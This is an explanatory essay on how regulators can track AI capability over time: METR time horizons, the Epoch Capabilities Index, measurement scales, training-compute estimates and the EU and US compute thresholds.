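# Designing long-running measurements of AI capability and risk that regulators can track

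## What a regulator needs from a measurement that runs for years

A measurement series of AI capability is a record of one quantity, measured repeatedly by a stated method so that readers can compare the values. Governments use such series to judge how fast AI is becoming more capable and, where the capabilities include breaking into computer networks or helping to make a weapon, more dangerous. These series usually measure a model, which is a program that a company has trained on very large amounts of data and that answers instructions with text, code or actions. An agent is a model combined with software that lets it use tools and work through a job in steps. Testers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and focus on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time of the test. Two of the best-known series are very new. METR, a non-profit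 in Berkeley that tests what AI agents can do, released its first in March 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, published its first analysis of trends that December.

Suppose a minister, worried about hacking, asks an official whether AI systems are more dangerous than they were last year. The official has two figures. Last year's is the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete by themselves, and this year's is the number of models that have completed a simulated multi-step attack. AISI runs both kinds of test. It reports that the length of task in its "narrow cyber suite" has been doubling every few months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of its attack simulations. Both results are worrying, but neither can be converted into the other, so the official can tell the minister that models hack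 well but not how much better they have become.

The mistake is harder to spot when both figures have the same name and unit. METR publishes a time horizon for the models it tests, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model has an even chance of completing. In January 2026 it enlarged the task suite behind the series, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives results on both suites. The horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 138 minutes on the old suite and 214 on the new one. For Claude Opus 4.5, a later model from Anthropic, it was 289 and 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 2.1 times as long as GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times as long on the new one. If an official takes GPT-5's old figure from last year's briefing note and Opus 4.5's new figure from this year's, the ratio is 2.3, which neither suite supports.

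### Series, indicators and triggers

A one-off evaluation tests whether one model has a dangerous capability, often just before its release. The testers can design whatever test gives the clearest answer. People who run a measurement for years give up some of that freedom, because officials care about the difference between readings, and any change in the test affects that difference.

It isn't obvious how much of a measurement has to stay the same over the years. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation chooses a scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools) for each new model by trying it out on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the full test. The scaffold can therefore change from model to model even though the rule for choosing it doesn't. This is probably the right choice for a regulator who wants to know what a model can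 do when skilled people use it, though the result also partly reflects the tester's skill.

An indicator is a series that officials watch and weigh with other evidence, with no automatic consequence. A trigger is a stated value or change in a series that sets off a legal duty, a review or a company commitment. The European Union's AI Act contains a trigger, since it places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues for a different kind of rule, which would require AI companies to track and publish indicators of recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI speeds up the development of the next AI. The same post reports that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If a law only required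 OpenAI to publish this rate every month, it would remain an indicator, but if a law sent in outside inspectors once the rate reached 60%, that value would be a trigger.

Companies also set triggers for themselves. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all AI development inside the company by then. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 had run 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If that index is the right measure for the threshold, the figure cannot settle whether the company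 has crossed it, because the trigger value of 2 lies inside the interval. This uncertainty matters much less to an official who uses the figure as an indicator, since even the low end of the interval means that progress sped up by half.

### Doubling time

Several of the AI series grow exponentially, or close to it: they multiply by about the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time is how long such a quantity takes to double. If a horizon starts at $x_0$ and has doubling time $D$, then after time $t$ it is

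$$x(t) = x_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}.$$

A horizon of one hour that doubles every four months reaches eight hours after one year and 64 hours after two. If it doubles every seven months instead, it reaches about 3.3 hours after one year and 11 after two. After two years the forecasts differ more than fivefold, although both start from the same point and grow exponentially.

People usually plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from one hour to two takes up as much room as the step from 32 to 64. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Fox's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises them to watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. This helps with noise, because the slope is estimated from many readings and the latest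 point from only one. But it also assumes that the slope stays the same when the test changes, which is not always true, as the example of the new METR suite below shows.

### Seven requirements

An official who wants to put this year's number beside last year's, and next year's beside both, needs the following from a series.

1. A stable method. The tasks, the scoring and the treatment of models stay the same, or the producer announces the change and measures its effect. Small things matter here. When METR moved its original tasks from its own software to Inspect, the testing framework that AISI developed, it ran five models on both platforms, and two of them scored significantly higher on the old one. The horizon of GPT-4o came out at 9.2 minutes on the old platform and 6.0 on Inspect.

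2. Room above the best model. A test can only rank models while some of its tasks still defeat them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, follows the decline of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 later reached 86.4%. Since 2024 all frontier models have landed between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there is almost nothing left to gain. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, doubted that anyone could still build a durable benchmark at all.

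3. Public data. Outsiders should be able to recompute the numbers. METR puts its raw results and its analysis code online. The report on Anthropic is at the other extreme: the company had the right to redact non-public information, and according to Infobae it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions.

4. A clear unit. An hour of skilled work means something to a minister. Log-perplexity, which OpenAI has proposed as a shared yardstick for safety standards, means very little: it measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. There is a technical problem as well, which Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out. Companies cut text into different pieces before they feed it to their models, and this alone changes the score. Microsoft could set its own 0.819 beside OpenAI's numbers only because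 it used the same pieces and the same test text. Even hours are less tidy than they look. When Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs, the difficulty of a task for an AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and both are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat.

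5. Stated uncertainty. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. GPT-5 had stood at about 3 hours six months earlier. Taken at face value, that is two doublings in six months, or a doubling time of three months. At the ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 the same sum gives eight months or six weeks. (METR fits its trend to many models, so its own doubling time is much steadier than this.)

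6. Timely release. A METR reading takes at least one to two weeks of work, and in mid-2026 its tracker named GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without one. Annual publication is far too slow for a quantity that doubles every four months, because it grows eightfold between editions.

7. A producer who will still exist in five years. AISI dates from November 2023. METR warns that it has limited capacity and may skip releases entirely. Neither has yet kept a series going for five years, so this requirement rests on a judgement about budgets and governments more than on any record.

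### Where the requirements collide

METR tried to meet two of these needs at once when it enlarged its task suite. By late 2025 the best models were solving most of the original 170 tasks, and the estimates for those models had become very imprecise. METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

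Revising the test suite changed the trend, even though the models were the same. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for recent models mostly rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, which raised yearly growth from about 4.6 times to about 6.9 times. METR points out that the new doubling time lies within the old estimate's confidence interval, though only just, since the interval runs from 129 to 211 days. METR adds that this interval describes a draw of entirely new tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so the overlap is less reassuring than it would be if the tasks were all new. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and judged the better suite to be worth the change.

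That judgement seems right, because the alternative was a stable series that could no longer register progress. But the change also made the unit less clear. METR had timed people on six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite, but on only five of the 31 in the new one. For the others, "hours of human work" is an estimate. Lee reckons that timing a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 in wages, and programmers with that many weeks to spare may be hard to find.

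METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated", and by May the tracker carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced another revision, with tasks that were far longer than the original ones and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), more open-ended. A regulator should expect to face this choice again each time the models' horizon has doubled a few times, which at the present pace is about once a year.

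Making tasks public can also leave a measurement with less room for higher scores. A task that anyone can download may end up in the training data of the next model, which can then pass without having the skill. METR therefore publishes its results but keeps some tasks private, and it runs open models on those tasks only through providers that store none of the data. Outsiders can redo the statistics, but they have to trust that the private tasks were fair and sensible.

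### Who produces the series, and what officials do with them

The main measurements currently come from four kinds of organisation. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how much computation was used to train each model and combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR produces the time horizons. AISI tests models for the British government in areas that include cyber security, biology and chemistry. It had evaluated over 30 models before it published trends. Until then, it had shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AI companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research.

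These producers can report very different numbers in the same unit. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, about 4 hours at 80% success, with company data on real research work. After his adjustments, agents in that data reach 80% only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about the real world. METR's documentation partly supports him, since it describes the test tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and the human times as those of a newcomer to the project. None of these figures is a mistake, but an official who quotes one has to say which tasks it was measured on.

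So far officials have mostly used the capability series as indicators, mainly through the International AI Safety Report, which is backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) announced the first of the report's interim updates, explaining that one report a year could not keep up. It cited the growth of task length from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. The report makes no recommendations based on such numbers, and *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) states that it endorses no particular policy or regulatory approach. The British government presented AISI's findings in a similar way in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which refers to "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation".

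In that role, a change of task suite causes some confusion and requires a footnote. But if a law had tied a duty to a time horizon of three hours, METR's January 2026 revision would have placed a legal obligation on OpenAI, because the change of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

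## Choosing what to measure and in what unit

When drafters write a time horizon of three hours into a law, they have chosen what to measure. They could instead have used an amount of computation, a share of test tasks solved, a sum of money, a stage in a simulated attack or a score on an index. The choice limits what officials can later say accurately about the numbers. Most of these units can't support even an ordinary claim such as "progress has doubled".

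### Orders, distances and multiples

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they don't show whether the winner won by a second or a minute. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as one from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, time or money, also has a true zero, so multiples make sense.

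A statement about measurements on a scale is meaningful only if it stays true after any permitted change to the scale's values. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, $y = mx + c$ with $m > 0$, which changes the numbers but not the ratio between two differences. A ratio scale allows only the multiplication, $y = mx$.

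Suppose the best model scores 10 in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the third. The yearly gain doubles, from 10 points to 20. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same scores become 3.3, 4.3 and 5.3, and the gain is steady. Both scales rank the models in the same order, so if the test establishes only their order, the scores give no reason to prefer either scale. This makes a rule about a level safer than a rule about pace. A model above 20 on the first scale is also above 4.3 on the second, but whether progress is "twice as fast as before" depends on the scale, so a rule about pace needs an interval scale.

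| Unit | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) | "This model took ten times as much computation as that one." | "It is ten times as capable." |
| Percentage of tasks solved | "It solved twice as many of these tasks." | "It is twice as skilled." |
| Human hours | "It completes tasks that take people twice as long." | "It does twice as much useful work." |
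| Dollars | "Customers spend three times as much on it." | "It is three times as dangerous." |
| Steps of a simulated attack | "It got to step 10, and last year's model stopped at step 5." | "It is twice as close to a real attack." |
| Index points | "It scores higher than last year's best model." | "At 150, it is 15% better than a model at 130." |

FLOP, hours and dollars are ratio scales of computation, time and money, but not of danger, so a reader cannot infer from a doubling in any of them that the danger has doubled.

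Percentages are also a weak measure because they depend on how many tasks the test's designer includes at each level of difficulty. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means solving 60 more problems, which could come from a real acceleration or from one new skill that happens to unlock 60 similar problems. The mix of problems can even change which model ranks higher. Vaintrob compares two of Google's Gemini 3 models. One solved about 40% of the problems in the lower tiers and 20% in the hardest, while the other solved 60% and 5%. Which is better at mathematics depends on what someone wants it for.

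Steps of a simulated attack have the same defect, since one step may take an expert ten minutes and the next a week. But they let a defender see where the model got stuck.

Dollars are a familiar unit, but measuring AI in dollars still requires a capability scale, because a price series has to account for this year's product being better than last year's. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, therefore has to estimate a capability number for each model first. No single benchmark covered all its models, and benchmarks stopped being useful during the period it studied.

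### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI built the ECI for much the same reason. Single benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models reach the top, as Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains, and few models have taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. It resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams. The theory estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the pupils together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question and the model's average score as its chance of success:

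$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ its slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes such differences to how much the questions vary in difficulty. A thousand questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply within a narrow range, while the same number of mixed difficulty cover a wide range but give a noisier reading.

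Epoch AI cleans benchmark scores before fitting a statistical model to them. According to its *Included benchmarks*, it rescales scores on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns 70% on a test with four options per question into 60%. It also rescales scores on tests with known errors so that the best attainable score counts as 100%. If an AI model has several scores on a benchmark because it was run with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch uses the highest.

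Then a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. The original version minimised squared errors. The current one is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model, and Epoch reports the mean and a 90% interval. The calculation leaves out missing scores, which are normal. Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Epoch now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it rates a model, since scores near the floor or ceiling give little information about its ability.

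Models can be compared even when some scores are missing. For example, suppose there are three benchmarks, and nobody has run an older model A on the hard one or a newer model B on the easy one.

| | Easy | Middle | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | no score |
| Model B | no score | 73% | 27% |

Four scores are too few to estimate the slopes as well, so let every slope be 0.1. Turning the formula round gives the distance between model and benchmark:

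$$\theta - b = \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

A is then 20 points above Easy and level with Middle, and B is 10 points above Middle and 10 below Hard. Setting A's ability at 130 gives Easy a difficulty of 110, Middle 130 and Hard 150, and gives B an ability of 140. The formula predicts the missing scores as 12% for A on Hard and 95% for B on Easy.

The comparison between A and B depends on Middle, the only test that both models took. Without it, B and Hard could move up or down the scale together and still fit every score. The comparison depends just as much on Middle's slope. If the slope were 0.2, the same two scores would put B only 5 points ahead of A.

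The 130 in the example was arbitrary, and so is the 130 on Epoch's scale. The model fits the scores equally well if every ability and difficulty moves up by the same amount, or if all the distances between them double and all the slopes halve. Someone therefore has to fix two points by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues had anchored the scale to WinoGrande, an old language test, which put GPT-5 at 2.65.

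One ECI point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. On any one benchmark, each point multiplies a model's odds of success by $e^a$, which raises them by about 8% on WeirdML and 23% on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI noted that 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

### When the ingredients change

Suppose Epoch adds a coding benchmark to the example, and A scores 27% on it and B scores 73%. B leads by 20 points based on that test alone and by 10 based on Middle alone, so the fit gives B a lead of about 15 points. B's lead has grown by about 5 points although neither model has changed.

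The real index often changes in this way. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Overview* gave 41 in June 2026, and by September there were 59. Epoch warns that values may shift slightly even for models with no new scores, and that it may revisit the two anchors. The choice of tests also affects how they are weighted. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions are the same. As with METR's two task suites, an official comparing two years should take both values from the same edition of the series.

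METR's time horizons were not an input when Epoch announced the index in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, so Ho and colleagues could use them as an outside check. Their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons ($R^2 = 0.85$). METR's series has since become one of the index's 59 components, so if a regulator finds that the two series agree today, that is partly because they share data.

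Any single number also hides differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involves images. Epoch acknowledges that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and a safety regulator would not want to miss a model built for biology or hacking. Epoch publishes a separate cyber index that draws on additional tests. The ECI also offers no good way to express "human level", because a single ranking cannot reproduce both people's results and those of many models. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* reports that most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles and do little better than chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

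### Lewis's argument against the vertical axis

Gregory Lewis made the general case in August 2026 and called it "a counsel of despair". He begins with two graphs that people use to summarise AI progress. The ECI climbs in a nearly straight line, and METR's horizon curves steeply upwards. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability. The first claim is close to arithmetic, because if 5 ECI points correspond to a doubling of the horizon, a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in hours.

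Interpreting a test score depends on two links. The score has to reflect skill at the kind of question on the test, and that skill has to reflect what people care about, such as being good at mathematics. Rough links are enough to rank pupils, so one who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who gets 4. But we can't say the first is 50% better, because measuring how much better requires both links to be almost exact.

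Lewis traces the ECI's distances to the S-shaped curve. In the example above, going from 50% to 73% counted as much as going from 27% to 50% only because the formula treats the two gains as equal. Other curves would give other distances, and the data give little reason to prefer one. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted Ho and colleagues' data almost as well as the S-curve did, with $R^2$ values of 0.864 and 0.868. He also cites their result that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 measured possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had been more impressed by the earlier step. Ho and colleagues suspected that sparse data on the oldest models caused the mismatch, while Lewis thinks the distances never measured impressiveness.

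Hours are also misleading if someone reads them as amounts of capability. With a doubling time of six months, the gain over the latest seven months always exceeds all earlier gains combined. Lewis gives METR horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. On this reading, the 426-minute gain from a routine update was a bigger advance than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5.

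Lewis also worries that designers write new tests around what current models can nearly do, as when reasoning tests followed the arrival of reasoning models. This could explain part of the apparent change of pace in 2024, though he calls his evidence for it far from conclusive.

One LessWrong reader replied to Lewis that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and that the ECI tracks METR's horizons, which gives some support for a common underlying ability. Lewis accepts this only as support for how the models are ranked. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged his favourite contrast, temperature. Two thermometers built on different physical principles agree exactly only at the points where they have been calibrated to agree, and one degree is much harder to achieve near absolute zero than in a warm room. Engineers still manage by listing the outcomes they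 need and the things they can measure, building a model that connects the two, and continuing to check it. The most useful question for an official came from another LessWrong reader, who asked whether any relevant measure was failing to improve and, if none was, how often the exact shape of the curve would matter.

Lewis seems right to object to any claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another, and officials should drop such claims. Regulators usually need to know whether models can now do a specific dangerous thing, rather than how much general capability they have. Lewis reaches roughly the same conclusion. For cyber security, he suggests looking at incidents, insurance premiums, published software flaws, test results and testimony together.

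### Inputs, abilities and harms

Lewis's list mixes things that happen at very different times, and a regulator has to know which of them give any warning.

Inputs are what goes into making a model, mainly computation and money. Companies plan them before the model exists, so they can be measured the longest before any harm. But the same inputs produce more capable models each year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability score has been falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, it would be 36 times smaller after two years. The estimate is very rough (their range runs from no fall at all to fiftyfold), but unless the true figure is at the bottom of that range, a FLOP limit that separates strong models from weak ones today will let strong ones through later.

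Abilities are what a model can do in a test. Results arrive around the time of release, or earlier if the company gives testers access. They therefore precede harm by however long it takes someone with bad intentions to get the model and learn to use it, which is probably much shorter for hacking than for a weapon that needs a laboratory. Test results don't show a regulator how much will change outside the test. Lewis notes that while the time horizons METR measured rose from about one hour to about five, its studies of programmers went from AI slowing them down by 20% to speeding them up by 20%, with many caveats.

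The law is ultimately about harms (incidents, losses and injuries), but these are the last thing to appear. A count of incidents depends on who reports them, and a low count could mean either that the models are not dangerous or that the safeguards are working. For a rare catastrophe, the count would stay at zero until the event it was supposed to warn of.

Some data fall between measures of AI capability and measures of harm. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures of software flaws spiked after Claude Mythos, and took this as a sign that AI was finding vulnerabilities at scale. This evidence came from real software rather than a test, and it was available within months. But people often report flaws so that they can be repaired, so the spike could precede either a wave of attacks or a period of safer software.

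A regulator who wants time to act has to rely on measures of inputs and abilities, and accept some false alarms. Harm data are still useful because they are the only way to find out afterwards whether the tests measured the right ability.

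## Training compute: how it is estimated and used in law

Training compute is the input that the EU, California and New York use to decide which models face their strictest rules, largely because a company has to reserve chips and electricity before training a model. Companies and outside researchers calculate the total number of arithmetic operations from either the hardware or the model, rather than counting each one.

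### Counting the operations

The hardware calculation is

$$C = N \times t \times P \times U$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $t$ the training time in seconds, $P$ the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and $U$ the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak that the chips reach on average. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

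Take a company that trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, and an H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second in the 16-bit number format that is common in training. At a utilisation of 35%, the total is

$$20{,}000 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \approx 5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

An outsider usually has to guess the utilisation. A guess of 25% gives about $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and 45% gives about $7 \times 10^{25}$. An outsider can also easily pick the wrong peak speed, because Nvidia's specifications include a figure twice as high for calculations that can skip zeros, which ordinary training rarely does.

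The other calculation needs only the size of the model and of its training data. Nearly all language models are transformers, a design that processes text in tokens (words or parts of words) using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a dense transformer, every parameter takes part in processing every token, and

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}.$$

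The factor of six comes from two stages. To process a token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, or about four more per parameter.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Meta's documentation also reports 30.8 million H100-hours, which would be $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ operations at peak speed, so the two calculations agree if utilisation was about 35%, a plausible value. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommends that companies report both calculations, because a large gap between them would point to a mistake or a false declaration.

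The formula greatly overestimates the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model if it counts all the parameters, because each token passes through only some of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation, with 37 billion, gives about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or a third of the EU's legal threshold of $10^{25}$. Counting all 671 billion gives $6 \times 10^{25}$, six times the threshold.

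### Estimating what companies keep secret

Outsiders can't do either calculation for most closed frontier models, because the developers don't publish the hardware or the size of the model. Epoch AI instead estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the amount that matches the model's score on each benchmark and takes the median. Newer models score higher for the same compute, so Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

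Epoch tested the method on held-out models whose training compute was known. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is tolerable for a model far above a legal threshold but not for one near it. Qwen-2.5 72B took $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, but the method estimated $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. A member of the Llama 3 family took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$, and the method estimated $2.0 \times 10^{25}$. A regulator relying on these estimates would have wrongly placed both models above the EU's threshold.

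These estimates also can't serve as evidence that compute predicts ability, since Epoch derived them from ability. Testing that relationship requires models whose developers disclosed their hardware or data, and few of those are at the frontier.

Epoch does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Part of their score comes from computation after training, which the curves would wrongly attribute to training. Epoch gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and judges only that they probably exceed $10^{25}$, given the models they likely build on and the hardware their developers own. Frontier models now routinely reason like this, their developers say little about how they trained them, and they score near the top of many older benchmarks. Comparable estimates for the closed models of 2026 are therefore missing,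 and the best-documented part of the series ends in about mid-2025.

### The legal lines

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model is in this group if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have them if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The company can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Unless the Commission agrees, the company must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

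The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line. Under Annex XIII of the Act, it should consider the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training as a substitute), the kinds of input and output, the results on benchmarks and the degree of autonomy, the reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end users. The Act presumes high reach if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU can use the model. Designation requires officials to build a case, whereas crossing the compute line is enough to start the duties.

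Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company's count should include the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning and the computation used to produce synthetic training data. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) presented the guidelines partly as a response to companies' complaints about the regulatory burden. A company may use either calculation as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. In the example above, a company that knew only that its utilisation was between 25% and 45% would just meet that standard. Someone who modifies another company's model generally takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

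Companies have to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that they will meet it. This can be very early, since the 20,000 chips in the example would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 17 days of a 90-day run. Erben and colleagues think that a company normally knows it will cross the threshold one to three weeks before its final pre-training begins. They recommend a short first notice when the company commits the chips, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. The drawback of the early notice is that officials learn that a large model is coming but almost nothing about what it will be able to do.

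American rules have set the threshold ten times higher, at $10^{26}$. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that level to the government, or above $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A Commerce Department rule from the same month would have restricted exports of the parameters of closed models trained above $10^{26}$, but the department dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

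The state laws have lasted longer. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small companies stay exempt from them even when large training runs become cheap. The law also asks a state agency to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though the legislature would have to make any change. New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same compute threshold, takes effect in January 2027.

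### How a fixed line ages

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fivefold growth, another factor of ten takes

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.43\ \text{years},$$

or about 17 months. When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, $10^{25}$ was close to the frontier, since Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$. Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took an estimated $4.6 \times 10^{26}$. That is 22 times as much as GPT-4 less than two years later, or very nearly fivefold growth a year.

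Training compute may not keep growing at this pace. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips only while they last longer or use a larger share of it. If their growth slowed to 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase would take about 30 months, so the threshold would still become outdated, but more slowly.

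By mid-2025 Epoch had counted 33 publicly disclosed models that it believed were trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and it could not rule out that another 22 were too. Epoch labels only nine of the 33 estimates high-precision. It labels ten speculative, and eight of those have no compute figure. The count leaves out fine-tuned versions of the same model, so a regulator who treated each version separately would have a longer list.

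Raising the threshold to $10^{26}$ would ease the Commission's workload for a while. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It estimates each year's largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and run length, then assumes that other models will be distributed below it as they have been in the past. The 2027 figure is about 10 if investment levels off and about 80 if it booms, but the count rises steeply over time in every scenario.

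Erben and colleagues still recommend a threshold of $10^{26}$, with a review twice a year. They want the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because regulators can examine only a limited number properly. On Epoch's mid-2025 list, only two models with a compute figure were above $10^{26}$, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, although some of the eight without a figure may also exceed it. If Epoch's median projection is right, more than 20 models will be above $10^{26}$ before 2027. Raising the threshold once would therefore keep the list at the intended size for perhaps a year.

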